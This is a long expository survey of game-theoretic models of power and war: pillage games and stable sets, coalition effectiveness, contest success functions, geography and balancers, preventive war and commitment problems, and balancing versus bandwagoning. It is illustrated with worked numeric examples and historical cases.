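B is stronger than C and always wants to take more from it. But C resists A only while it has something to lose. If B takes everything C has left, it loses the protection of C's 20 units of personal strength against A, and A can then take everything. B would therefore like to leave C a tiny amount, but however small that amount is, B could take half of it and still be safe from A. Because B has no best place to stop, no division on this path can belong to a stable set. A stable set would have to include one of these divisions, so no stable set exists.

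In the wealth-only game, the same path ends safely at 50, 50 and 0, because C's support adds nothing once its wealth is gone. The failure also depends on wealth being infinitely divisible. If there were a smallest unit of wealth, B could leave C with one unit, and this particular failure would not occur.

When there is no stable set, this method cannot identify which divisions would last, but the actors would not necessarily fight forever.

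### When one actor has an advantage of its own

In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) let personal strength differ among three actors. One actor might be more cohesive, for example, or more centrally located. If the other two actors have no personal strength, a stable set exists when A's strength is zero or at least a third of the total wealth, but not when it is in between.

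Suppose A has 40 units of personal strength and there are 100 units of wealth. The stable set contains the three divisions in which one actor owns everything, along with these:

| Wealth of A, B, C | Total strength of A, B, C |
| --- | --- |
| 30, 70, 0 | 70, 70, 0 |
| 30, 0, 70 | 70, 0, 70 |
| 30, 35, 35 | 70, 35, 35 |

Total strength is now 140, and A has exactly half of it in all three rows. The limit of one half still applies, but to strength rather than wealth. A's advantage lets it threaten everyone while it is still fairly poor, so the others can tolerate its having at most 30 units of wealth.

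If A's personal strength is only 20, the problem of the last coin returns. Suppose B has 60 units of wealth, half of the total strength of 120, and A and C share the other 40 units of wealth. If A has very little wealth, C is stronger and can take almost all of A's wealth. But A will not help C against B once A has no wealth left to lose. If A's personal strength is 40 instead, A is always stronger than C in this position, so C cannot start taking A's wealth.

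Personal strength can also be so large that even an actor who owned all the wealth could not resist the other two. The only possible stable set then consists of the three divisions in which two actors have 50 units each. This set remains stable, with the same divisions, as long as the strongest actor's personal strength exceeds the weakest's by no more than half of the total wealth. Beyond that limit, no stable set exists, because the strongest actor could rob the weakest of its 50 units even with no wealth of its own.

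Kerber and colleagues find that for many combinations of personal strength, no stable set exists, which makes the theory hard to test. Distance can also prevent a stable set from existing. In Jung's version of the wealth-only game, actors can combine their power only if they meet in the same region, and no stable set exists with four actors and two regions. But if the actors can foresee where each seizure will lead, the lasting divisions of wealth are the same with or without regions.

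A game can also have more than one stable set. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) describes a game in which one powerful actor can overcome three weaker ones except at four particular divisions of wealth. Coalitions of the weaker actors can replace each of these divisions with the next, in a cycle. One stable set contains two of the four divisions, and a second contains the other two. The example is artificial, but it shows that actors can know everyone's strength exactly and still need to agree on which divisions they expect to last.

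## How the limit moves when strength does not simply add up

The limit of one half depends on the assumptions that allies' strengths add up and that the stronger side always wins. But real allies quarrel over command and hold back troops, and the weaker side sometimes wins.

### Allies who fight below their combined strength

Suppose a coalition fights with only a fraction φ of its members' summed strength, while a single actor fights at full strength. If the largest actor has a share s of all resources, the others have 1 − s and can bring φ(1 − s) against it. They can match it as long as s ≤ φ(1 − s), which rearranges to s ≤ φ/(1 + φ).

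| φ | Largest share the others can match | Share a coalition needs to match a single actor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |

These values of φ are only illustrations. A value below 1 works like the supermajority threshold in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, except that it applies only to coalitions.

The resting point of the threat game moves too. In the system of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, E saved itself by giving A 30 units, which brought A to 150. If φ is 0.8, the others can hold A off only until it reaches about 133 units. E then needs to give A only about 13 units, because nobody can safely help A beyond that point, and E keeps about 27 units instead of 10. But if φ is 0.5, the four smaller states can bring only 90 units against A's 120, so A can take everything with only 40 percent of all resources, and no gift can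 prevent it.

One reason for a low φ is that allies may fight separately. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester worked out that when every soldier can fire at any enemy, an army's fighting strength grows with the square of its size. Suppose a leader has 40 units and four opponents have 15 each. If the four fight together, their 60 units win easily. If the leader meets them one at a time, its strength is 40², or 1,600, against a total of four times 15², or 900, so it beats all four and has about 26 units left. When n equal opponents fight one at a time, φ is 1/√n, so four of them can stop a leader only if it holds no more than 33 percent of all resources, and nine only if it holds no more than 25 percent.

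If the opponents fight as one army, the square law leaves the limit at half, because squaring the two sides' strengths does not change which is larger (60² is greater than 40², just as 60 is greater than 40). Increasing returns therefore hurt a coalition only to the extent that its forces are divided.

φ could also be above 1. Gannon (2025), in *Complementarity in alliances*, finds evidence that states in cooperative security arrangements take on different functions. Allies that specialise might achieve more together than the sum of what each could do alone.

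### Looking for φ in the historical record

The most relevant measurements come from *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (Kenkel and Ramsay 2016), which fitted a model to 2,295 international disputes between 1816 and 2001. In the model, each state chooses how much effort to make, and its contribution is that effort multiplied by its military effectiveness. A side's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total contributions.

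In this model, effort reduces a member's payoff. Taken literally, the formulas imply that a side would leave all the fighting to whichever member can produce strength with the smallest loss of payoff, and the others would add nothing. Real coalitions are rarely so lopsided, but the example shows that no single φ could describe all of them, because the discount depends on who the members are and how hard each one tries.

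The later version of this work, *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), argues that free riding and competition between partners make a coalition's power differ from the sum of its members' power. It finds that demographic and economic characteristics matter most for military effectiveness. The 2016 version found no discernible effect of economic or political characteristics on states' ability and willingness to fight, so the estimates seem sensitive to how the model is set up.

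Battle records are at best suggestive evidence about φ. An analysis of 492 major battles between 1900 and 2003 in Military Strategy Magazine found that coalitions fighting side by side won almost 54 percent of their engagements. We cannot infer φ from this rate without knowing how large the two sides were, because a coalition could outnumber its enemy, lose much of the advantage through poor coordination, and still win slightly more than half the time.

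Unified command should raise φ. Morey (2018) describes how the Western allies put their armies under Marshal Foch during the German advance of 1918 and won the war that autumn. But American reinforcements were arriving in large numbers at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the new command contributed.

In Wolford's (2026) model of deterrence, making a coalition larger or more capable can strengthen or weaken its ability to deter an enemy, depending on how far one great power dominates the coalition.

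### When the stronger side only probably wins

A contest success function turns the strengths of two sides into each side's probability of winning. In a common version, an attacker of strength a defeats a defender of strength d with probability a<sup>k</sup>/(a<sup>k</sup> + d<sup>k</sup>). The exponent k measures how decisive an advantage in strength is.

| Share of strength | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
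| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

As k grows, the function approaches the old rule that the larger side always wins. For any finite k, no actor can guarantee its survival, because even a much weaker attacker sometimes wins. System stability in the strict sense is then impossible unless no actor has a reason to attack.

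Whether an actor gains by attacking depends on what it would have had in peace. If actors share a prize in proportion to their strength, an actor with 60 percent of the strength gets 60 percent of the prize without fighting. If k is 2 and it attacks all the others together, it wins the whole prize with a probability of 69 percent, so it gains on average. An actor with 40 percent would win with a probability of only 31 percent, so it would be worse off on average. The break-even point is exactly half for any k above 1. The majority limit therefore still determines when a leader wants to attack, even though it no longer determines who wins.

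When k is below 1, this reverses. At k = 0.5, an actor with 40 percent of the strength wins about 45 percent of the time, so the weaker side wants to fight. Polborn and Polborn think values of 1 or more are more realistic.

Uncertainty matters more when allies' combined strength is also less than the sum of their separate strengths. The leader then gains on average by attacking whenever s/(1 − s) is greater than φ<sup>k/(k − 1)</sup>. If φ is 0.8 and the larger side wins for certain, the leader needs just over 44 percent of all resources. At k = 5 it needs 43 percent, and at k = 2 only 39 percent. At k = 2, a leader with 40 percent would probably lose, but its 41 percent chance of winning everything is worth slightly more than the 40 percent it already has. This assumes that the leader cares only about the average amount of resources it can expect to end up with.

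### Allies who expect to fight each other

Polborn and Polborn apply this function to three actors, X, Y and Z, in increasing order of strength. Losers are permanently eliminated, and winners do not absorb the losers' strength. Nobody can buy off an attacker or promise not to attack a partner later. When only two actors are left and k is above 1, the stronger always attacks the weaker, because its chance of winning is greater than its share of the prize. Any fight therefore leads to a single survivor.

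In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a weaker partner refuses to join a coalition if the stronger partner would eliminate it afterwards. If outcomes are uncertain, the weaker partner might win that second fight. Suppose X, Y and Z have 30, 33 and 37 percent of the strength and k is 2. X and Y together beat Z 74 percent of the time, and X then beats Y 45 percent of the time. Overall, X wins 34 percent of the time and Y wins 41 percent, compared with their peacetime shares of 30 and 33 percent. Both therefore gain by attacking Z, although each knows that it will have to fight the other afterwards.

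A higher exponent makes the second fight more predictable and the coalition less attractive to X. In this example, X is no longer willing to join once k reaches about 8.7.

The two strongest actors can also combine against the weakest. Suppose X, Y and Z hold 20, 39 and 41 percent and k is again 2. X refuses to join Y because it would probably lose to Y later. But Y and Z are nearly equal and can easily eliminate X together. Doing so first raises Y's expected share from 39 to 45 percent and Z's from 41 to 49 percent. A coalition of the strongest and the weakest is not a separate threat, because it is profitable for both members only when the other two coalitions are also profitable for theirs.

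Partners often fall out after winning. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* counts 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815, and in 12 of them at least two members later went to war with each other. It also finds that a powerful defeated enemy can hold the winners together. Polborn and Polborn's model cannot capture this effect because defeated actors disappear from it.

One of their historical examples is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Joseph Stalin first allied with Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev against Leon Trotsky. He then expelled both allies with the help of Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky, while Trotsky stood aside. Stalin removed Trotsky next, and then his remaining partners in 1929 and 1930. The sequence fits the model, but Stalin's partners may simply have failed to foresee that he would turn on them.

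An earlier contest model by Garfinkel (2002) also assumes that allies cannot commit to a division of the winnings, so they spend further resources fighting each other over the prize after they win. Even so, alliances tend to make conflict less severe overall than if everyone fought alone.

### How one attacker can force a bystander to choose

A coalition needs its members' consent, but one actor can start a war on its own. Suppose X, Y and Z have 20, 35 and 45 percent of resources and k is 5. X would not agree to join Y against Z, since that would cut X's expected share to about 4 percent. But if Y attacks Z anyway, X can no longer choose peace.

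| | X's expected share | Y's expected share | Z's expected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peace | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Y attacks Z and X stays out | 2.6% | 20.9% | 76.5% |
| Y attacks Z and X joins Y | 4.2% | 69.0% | 26.8% |

X joins Y because it would rather face Y than Z in the last fight. Y can predict this, so it attacks. Polborn and Polborn prove that when no actor has half of the total strength and all three differ in strength, Y will attack if k is high enough. They suggest that the First World War could be read similarly, with Serbia and Austria starting a war that Russia and Germany would join but were not keen to begin.

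X could prevent the attack if it could credibly promise to stay out of any war that Y started, because Y's expected share would then fall from 35 to 21 percent. Unlike the agreements that worried Wagner, this promise would protect all three actors.

The result is less convincing at very high exponents. If k were 20, X would join Y for a less than one in 70,000 chance of being the final survivor. An actor in that position might well stay out from spite, and Y would then regret attacking.

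In this model, a third actor either helps the weaker side or stays out. *What Makes a World War* (Ruggiero 2023) uses disputes from 1816 to 2014 to estimate a different model, in which countries are also uncertain about who else will fight. Ruggiero finds that as power becomes more unequal, countries on the stronger side become more willing to join in.

A state can also gain by staying out of a war. Suppose X, Y and Z have shares of 12, 42 and 46 percent, k is 1.6, and Z attacks X. Y could help X, but it does slightly better by letting X and Z fight and then facing the winner. Y's expected share rises to 51 percent, Z's rises to 48, and X's falls to about 1. Y has no reason to save X, even though everyone knows that Z will probably attack Y next.

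### Which divisions stay at peace

Three equal actors are not safe in this model. If k is 2, any two of them fighting together have an 80 percent chance of beating the other one, and then an even chance against each other. So each of the two can expect 40 percent of the prize instead of one third. The same problem exists for every k above 1.

Unequal actors can be safe if the exponent is right. With shares of 21, 30 and 49 percent and k = 1.2, every possible attack fails to attract somebody it needs:

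- X can expect only 20.2 percent if it joins Y against Z.
- Y can expect 29.6 percent if it joins Z against X.
- Z can expect 47 percent if it fights the other two one at a time, and slightly less than 49 percent if they unite.

The margins are very small, and a slightly different division would give someone a reason to attack.

At a lower exponent, the weaker partner has a better chance in the second fight, so agreed coalitions become more attractive. At a higher exponent, X would join Y against Z once a war had started, so Y has a reason to start a war. Polborn and Polborn find no stable divisions when k is below 1 and practically none when it is above 20. Between these values, stability is most likely when the strongest actor has just under half of the total. They do not fix the order in which actors can attack or make offers. Fixing it could eliminate some stable divisions but would not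 create new ones.

They report stable divisions at exponents as high as 3, but at least one of their examples, with shares of 10, 40 and 50 percent for X, Y and Z and k at 2.2, seems to be wrong. Under the model's own rules, Z could attack Y, and X would stay out because doing so raises its chance of final victory from 2.3 to 3.5 percent. Z's chance of final victory would then be 60 percent, well above its 50 percent share. The range of exponents that allow stability may therefore be narrower than they claim.

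### What fighting costs

The same example shows how the destruction caused by war can change who the victim is. Polborn and Polborn assume that each battle destroys part of the prize, and that evenly matched battles destroy the most. Z would then lose too much by fighting Y. But Z can eliminate X with little destruction and afterwards live in peace with Y, because neither wants the losses of another war. Z's expected share rises from 50 to 52 percent, and Y's rises from 40 to 44 percent if it stays out, while X is worse off.

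The destruction caused by fighting also moves the point at which a leader gains by attacking everyone else. In Polborn and Polborn's formula, the fraction of the prize that a battle destroys equals the weaker side's chance of winning it. At k = 2.2, a leader with 60 percent of the strength wins 71 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the prize is left. It can therefore expect about 50 percent of the original prize from attacking, so it prefers peace. It gains by attacking only when it has more than about 66 percent of the strength.

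Risk aversion has a similar effect, since a risk-averse leader might reasonably prefer 45 percent of the prize for certain to a 60 percent chance of all of it.

Losses from war can also protect a weak state when the outcome is certain. In the system of 80, 80, 60 and 40 units, the three larger states have no reason to eliminate the smallest if they would lose more than 40 units in the war.

Losses in transfer can hurt a weak state whose safety depends on giving resources to another state. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) studies two players who face a common adversary in separate contests and can pass resources to each other, but lose some on the way. A similar loss would make it harder for E to save itself in the system of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units. If a fifth of what it gives is lost, E has to give just over 33 units to bring A to half of what remains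 in the system, which leaves E with fewer than 7. If half is lost, E has to give all 40, so the gift cannot save it.

### Balancers and central powers

Strength also depends on where a state has to use it. An army that can defend its own territory may be much weaker after crossing a sea. In chapter 6 of *The Balance of Power*, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) add geography to their theory and find a fundamental conflict between being a balancer and being a central power.

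Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, had studied the same problem with three countries. They found that only particular countries, such as Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, can be balancers in a stable system. If geography is left out, any essential state could hold the balance. They also found that a central country, such as Germany between 1871 and 1945, faces different strategic demands than peripheral countries do.

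An example shows why position matters. One state has 40 units and the other two have 30 each. In the first version, the 40-unit state is an island, and forces crossing the sea in either direction lose half their strength. In the second, it lies between the other two, which can reach it at full strength but can help each other only at half strength. As in the basic model, the larger side always wins.

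| | Island | Central state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength the other two can bring against it | 30 | 60 |
| Strength it can bring against one of them | 20 | 40 |
| Strength defending that state if the third helps | 60 | 45 |
| Share above which it could still conquer that state | 67% | 43% |

The island is safe even if the other two combine, and it threatens neither of them on its own. It can tip a war between them by adding 20 units to one side, so it is well placed to be a balancer. The central state can also tip a war, but it is within everyone's reach, so its neighbours can defeat it together. They also have more reason to fear it.

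Distance also makes a balancer less useful. If two mainland states have 45 and 25 units and an island state has 30, the island can add only 15 units to the weaker mainland state's 25. The stronger mainland state then wins by 45 to 40 with less than half of all resources. The sea protects the island but lowers the limit for states that depend on the island's help.

The central state's limit depends on how its two neighbours respond. If it grows to 44 units and they have 28 each, neither can save the other by helping to defend it, because 28 units plus half of 28 is only 42. They can still defeat the central state if both attack it, with 56 units against its 44. But each neighbour must be willing to invade when the other is attacked, and the central state has a strong incentive to defeat one before the other is ready.

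## Growth towards a majority and preventive war

In the threat game, resources stop moving once one state has exactly half of them, but only because the total is fixed. If states can grow, a state with less than half may later have more than half, and the others have to decide whether to act while they can still stop it.

Niou and Ordeshook's 1987 article on preventive war models this problem over two periods. In the first, each state divides its resources between defence, which protects it in that period, and investment, which grows but offers no protection until the second period. As in the static model, states put survival first and the larger side always wins.

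### Equal returns and unequal growth

Suppose A, B, C and D start with 120, 80, 60 and 40 units. In equilibrium, each keeps 40 for defence and invests the rest. If investments grow to five times their size, this is the result:

| | Start | Defence | Investment | Next period | Share at start | Share next period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 120 | 40 | 80 | 440 | 40% | 51% |
| B | 80 | 40 | 40 | 240 | 27% | 28% |
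| C | 60 | 40 | 20 | 140 | 20% | 16% |
| D | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 13% | 5% |

A becomes predominant even though every state gets the same return on each unit it invests. Each state must devote 40 units to its safety, which is a third of A's resources and all of D's, so A can invest the most and D cannot grow at all.

The figure of 40 comes from the conditions for survival. If all four states keep 40 units, it takes three of them to win, so each is essential. A state that kept only 39 would be inessential, because any two of the others would hold 80 of the 159 units available for fighting. The states cannot all keep more than 40, because D has no more than that. If they settled on a lower figure such as 30, A could keep 91 units instead and overpower the other three together.

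Whether A passes half depends on how fast investments grow. If they grow to g times their size, A has 40 + 80g units in the next period and the others have 120 + 60g between them. A has more than half only if g is greater than 4. If g is 3.5, A has 49 percent.

### Ways to stop A

In the first period, B, C and D still have 180 units to A's 120. They could lose up to a third of their combined strength through poor coordination and still match A. Once the investments have grown, they have 420 units to A's 440, so they could not match A even with perfect coordination.

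A's rivals could attack it at once. In the static model, A would save itself by giving B 70 units, which would bring B to half of the total. All four states would survive, but the others would then have to watch B, since any further gain would give it a majority.

They could also use the threat of war to make A grow a little less. If A kept 45 units for defence instead of 40, it would finish with exactly half of all resources. A gift of two units to B would have the same effect if B invested them.

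B and C could instead leave A alone and destroy D. D's 40 units earn nothing because D needs all of them for defence. If B and C took 20 each and invested them, those 40 units would become 200.

| What happens before investments grow | A | B | C | D | A's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 440 | 240 | 140 | 40 | 51% |
| A keeps five more units for defence | 420 | 240 | 140 | 40 | 50% |
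| A gives B two units to invest | 430 | 250 | 140 | 40 | 50% |
| B and C divide D's units and invest them | 440 | 340 | 240 | 0 | 43% |

The weakest state can therefore be the victim of a policy meant to restrain the strongest. B and C need A to stay neutral, because A and D together have 160 units to their 140, and D would willingly give A resources in return for protection. A might still agree to stay neutral if the alternative were a war against all three. B and C also have to act early, because taking D's units after the other investments had grown would not keep A below half.

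With D gone, B and C would have to spend more on defence too. If each kept only 40 units, A could stop investing and overpower them both with its 120 units. If all three survivors kept 60 units, they would finish with 360, 260 and 160, and A would have 46 percent of the total.

### Why a state at half stays there

Niou and Ordeshook's main result is that no state becomes predominant if the system is stable at the start. Until a growing state reaches a majority, the others can still resist it, and they have strong reason to, since a predominant state could eliminate them.

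Even a state that already has exactly half of the resources can be defeated if it tries to grow. Suppose A has 150 units and the others have 150 between them. Neither side can defeat the other, and A would gain a majority by growing slightly faster than the others. But to grow, A has to take units out of defence. If it invests even one while the others keep all 150 of theirs in defence, they can defeat it by 150 to 149.

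A can therefore invest only as much as the others do. If they invest 60 units and keep 90, A must also keep at least 90. If A also invests 60 and both investments grow to five times their size, each side finishes with 390. But if A's investment grew to six times its size and the others' to only five, A would pass half. To prevent this, the others would have to keep everything for defence and force A to do the same. The threat of war would then hold A at half, but no one would grow.

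*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes how such a sacrifice can itself lead to war. A state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would take more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. If A is slightly below half, the others can still win, and a single war may look like a smaller loss than giving up growth indefinitely.

### What the others need to know

Short-sighted states would see nothing wrong at the start of the example, when A has 40 percent and every state is essential. Even farsighted states could easily get the forecast wrong. If they expected investments to grow to 3.5 times their size and they actually grew to 5 times, they would find out about A's majority only once A had it. They would also have to check whether A was investing 80 units or the 75 that would leave it at half, which is a small difference to detect from estimates of a rival's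 budget.

States in the model also know what a predominant state would do. In *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026), by contrast, an attacker strikes one victim while a second state tries to work out whether it is next. The second state can join after seeing the first resist, so the two would always fight together if the second knew it was a target. It stays out only because the attacker's motive might be specific to the first victim.

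Suppose a victim loses 10 if it is conquered and 1 if it fights, and the attacker beats the two states together 30 percent of the time. A bystander that joins the first victim then loses 4 on average, so it joins only if its chance of being the next victim is above 40 percent. Suppose also that the attacker's gain from each victim is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the first victim is known to be the more valuable. If the attacker loses 0.2 by attacking, the bystander should put its chance of being next at two in three, and it joins. If the attacker loses 0.5, that chance is only one in three, so the bystander stays out and the first victim surrenders because it would almost certainly lose alone.

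A higher cost of aggression can make it easier to take victims one at a time, even though it ought to deter attacks. An attacker that accepts the higher cost seems to the bystander more likely to have a special reason for attacking. At the higher cost there is also an equilibrium in which the bystander would join the victim, so the attacker never attacks. Che and colleagues give the 1938 Munich Agreement as an example of a demand that looked limited when Hitler made it.

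Investment should be even harder to interpret than a first attack, since peaceful states invest too. A coalition that waits for proof of A's intentions could easily miss the one period in which it can act, because A may already have its majority by then.

### Why a rising actor cannot promise restraint

A could promise to leave the others alone after it has grown. They would all avoid the losses of a war, and A might mean it. But nobody could hold A to the promise once it had 51 percent of the resources. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* set out this explanation of preventive war in 1995, and Powell later generalised it.

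In Powell's version, two states divide a benefit in every period, say 100 units. War permanently destroys part of the benefit, say a fifth, and gives the winner all the rest from then on. Suppose the rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today and a 70 percent chance from the next period onwards.

If the declining state fights now, it expects 60 percent of the 80 units that would remain, or 48 per period. If it waits, the rising state will expect 56 units per period from a war and accept nothing less, which leaves 44 for the declining state. The declining state therefore fights if it cares enough about the future. Both would do better with a permanent division of 52 for the declining state and 48 for the rising one, which expects only 32 from a war today. But the rising state would abandon that division as soon as it could get 56 from a war. It could hand over all 100 units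 in the first period, but that would not make up for the permanent loss afterwards if the declining state is patient.

Very patient states fight whenever Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the stronger side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, they fight when the rise is more than 25 percentage points. More generally, states fight when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

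The majority limit produces the largest possible shift. If the larger side always wins and the others act as one, A's chance of victory jumps from zero to 100 percent as it crosses half. The formula predicts war whenever fighting would destroy less than half of the benefits. The jump is much smaller if strength only affects the odds. With a contest exponent of 5, going from 49 to 51 percent of total strength raises A's chance from 45 to 55 percent, and war follows only if it would destroy less than about 9 percent of the benefits.

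Concessions can create the same problem when they make the other side stronger. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which states bargain over territory that is a source of military power. If small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight, and one keeps giving ground. Fighting can start when the next concession includes something, such as a mountain pass, that changes the odds abruptly. A concession that took a state from just below half of all resources to just above half would also change the odds abruptly. This fits the threat game, where victims never give that much.

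Information does not solve a commitment problem, and sometimes it makes war more likely. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, and it went to war.

### Slow growth, sudden armament and other responses

Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause war, sometimes after a delay, even when each step is too small to be worth a war. In the example above, the rising state's chance of winning could go from 40 to 70 percent in three steps of 10 points, each well below the 25 needed for war. The declining state would still end up with 44 units per period, instead of the 48 it could expect from fighting at the start. If it is patient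 enough, getting more than 48 for a few periods along the way will not make up for that loss.

Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* puts more weight on decisions to arm than on economic growth. Japan and Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s, but they did not build powerful militaries, and the United States never treated them as threats. Iran was not gaining economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position. The 1987 model cannot represent this distinction, because it treats all resources as potential strength and lets a state with a majority use that strength at once.

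Levy argues that a shift in power can weaken a state's bargaining position enough to provoke a preventive strike even if the rising state does not draw level with its rival. He distinguishes preventive war, which a state wants now to avoid fighting later on worse terms, from a preemptive strike, which a state makes because it thinks it has no choice, though it does not want a war. Levy's example is 1914, when German leaders wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would take the blame.

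A declining state can also respond without going to war. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), it can keep up trade barriers against its rival. Although the barriers don't slow the shift in power, they shrink the benefits that the two states are dividing. This leaves everyone worse off, but it may make a preventive war less tempting.

The commitment account has trouble explaining why a rising state would start a war, since it should want peace until it is stronger. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while they were weak but rising. The account is also hard to test statistically. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that tests require a measure of how leaders expected power to shift, which observed power does not provide.

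The larger a state's expected advantage, the harder it is to believe its promise of restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals before gaining a decisive advantage from AI. It adds that rivals may believe the country's present intentions are benign but still doubt that those intentions would last after the change in power.

### When benefits lag behind power

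Growth can also cause a dispute over who gets what today. Powell's 1996 model has two states whose relative power is fixed, each unsure how willing the other is to bear the losses of a war. If one state would gain by fighting, the other has to decide how much to offer it. A bigger offer makes an attack less likely but leaves less for the state making the offer, so that state will often accept some risk of war.

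Suppose a state has half of the territory but an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and the cost of war to each side is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of all the territory. A rival whose cost is low offers no concession and faces a 30 percent risk of attack. A rival whose cost is 60 percent of the territory's value offers the state enough territory to raise its share to 60 percent, which cuts the risk to 20 percent. The probability of war, averaged over all possible costs, is 21 percent.

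If p is a state's chance of winning and q is its share of the benefits, the probability of war in this example is |p − q| − (p − q)<sup>2</sup> until the gap reaches one half, after which it stays at 25 percent. War never happens when p equals q, whether both are 50 percent or 90 percent. The two schools that argued over whether equality or preponderance keeps the peace therefore both left out the existing division of benefits. Powell suggests that this omission may partly explain why statistical studies disagreed.

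Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2019), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where war shifts both military power and political power, which they define as the ability to secure a share of resources in peacetime. In the one-period version, a group with 60 percent of military power and 40 percent of political power attacks whenever the cost of war is below 20 percent of what is at stake. Groups that consider the future are usually more aggressive, because the winner gains power as well as resources. One of their examples is the Houthis in Yemen, who were militarily strong but politically under-represented before the civil war that began in 2014.

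This cause of war cannot arise in Niou and Ordeshook's model, where a single quantity measures both power and benefits. The others do not object to A's present share, but they fear what it could do with a majority.

### Survival without peace

*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) extends the bargaining account to any number of countries, whose military strength varies partly by chance and partly with how much each country consumes. In the model, if countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads through the whole network, even though every country has complete information.

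Patience makes cooperation harder here, probably for the same reason as in the two-state example, although it often helps cooperation in other repeated games. Krainin and Wiseman find that peace among less patient countries is easier to sustain if all are equally strong or if something preserves the existing inequalities. The number of countries has no consistent effect on peace, though Wagner found that it matters for survival.

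Niou and Ordeshook's result also concerns survival and the prevention of a majority, and it relies on states being willing to fight. If B, C and D attack A in time, all four states can survive the war. If they let A grow peacefully to 440 units, the other three survive from then on only if A lets them.

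## Whether the coalitions that could form do form

In the preventive-war model, the other states always stop a rising state before it gains a majority. Real states might stand aside or even help it. Most of the historical evidence is about whether states choose to oppose a rising state, not whether a coalition would be strong enough to stop it.

### What a third state gains from each side

Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) models this decision with three states. When one state attacks another, the third can balance by joining the target, bandwagon by joining the attacker, or wait. Powell finds no general tendency to balance.

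For example, A, B and C hold 45, 30 and 25 units, and A attacks B. If C joins the winning side, the two partners divide the loser's units in proportion to their strength. If C joins the losing side, it loses everything. If it waits, it keeps its 25 units. The next table gives C's expected number of units, calculated with the contest success function, in which a higher exponent k makes an advantage in strength more decisive.

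| k | C joins B | C joins A | C waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 27 | 30 | 25 |
| 5 | 33 | 35 | 25 |
| 8 | 38 | 36 | 25 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 25 |

C is more likely to win with A, the stronger partner, but gets a smaller share of the winnings. At k = 1 these two effects cancel exactly, so C should wait if fighting itself causes any losses. At k = 2 the better odds matter more than the smaller share, and C should join A. C does best by joining B only when k is above about 6, because B and C together are then likely enough to win and C gets a larger share of the winnings.

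As fighting costs rise, balancing stops being worthwhile before bandwagoning does. If fighting costs C three units and k is 2, C does worse by joining B than by waiting, but it still gains by joining A. B and C together hold 55 percent of all resources, enough to check A, but C has no reason to join B.

The answer changes if C expects the winner to attack again. After a war between A and B, the winner would have 75 units to C's 25, and at k = 2 it would win a second war 90 percent of the time. Former partners might also fight each other.

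| C's choice at k = 2 | If the survivors keep the peace | If the survivors fight again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Join B | 27 | 25 |
| Join A | 30 | 20 |
| Wait | 25 | 10 |

C should join A if it trusts the survivors to keep the peace, and B if it does not, because B would be the easier opponent in a second war. The distribution of resources is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to predict which side C will take.

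A will also consider what C is likely to do. If C would join A in the first case, A can expect 54 units from attacking, so it attacks. If C would join B in the second case, A can expect only 40, less than the 45 it already has, so it does not attack. Someone who studied only the wars that took place would see C helping attackers but never victims, even if C would often have helped a victim.

In Powell's account, a threatened state can move more of its own resources into defence or try to defuse the threat instead of aligning with other states. A state without allies may therefore still be responding to a threat.

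### Stronger allies want more

In *Multilateral War Bargaining*, Krainin (2014) finds a similar trade-off in a model where three players bargain with full information. A stronger ally makes a threat against the remaining player more effective but also demands a larger share of what the alliance gains. Balancing alliances form when a player's payoff within an alliance always falls as its partner's resources rise, and bandwagoning alliances form when that payoff always rises.

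Many cases will fall between these two conditions. In the example above, at k = 2 and with peace after the war, C's ideal partner would hold about 46 of the 75 units that do not belong to C. With a larger partner, C would lose more from its smaller share than it would gain from the higher chance of winning.

War never happens in Krainin's model, although the threat of war determines who allies with whom. An alliance can therefore affect how resources are divided without fighting. This is another reason a list of wars is a poor record of balancing.

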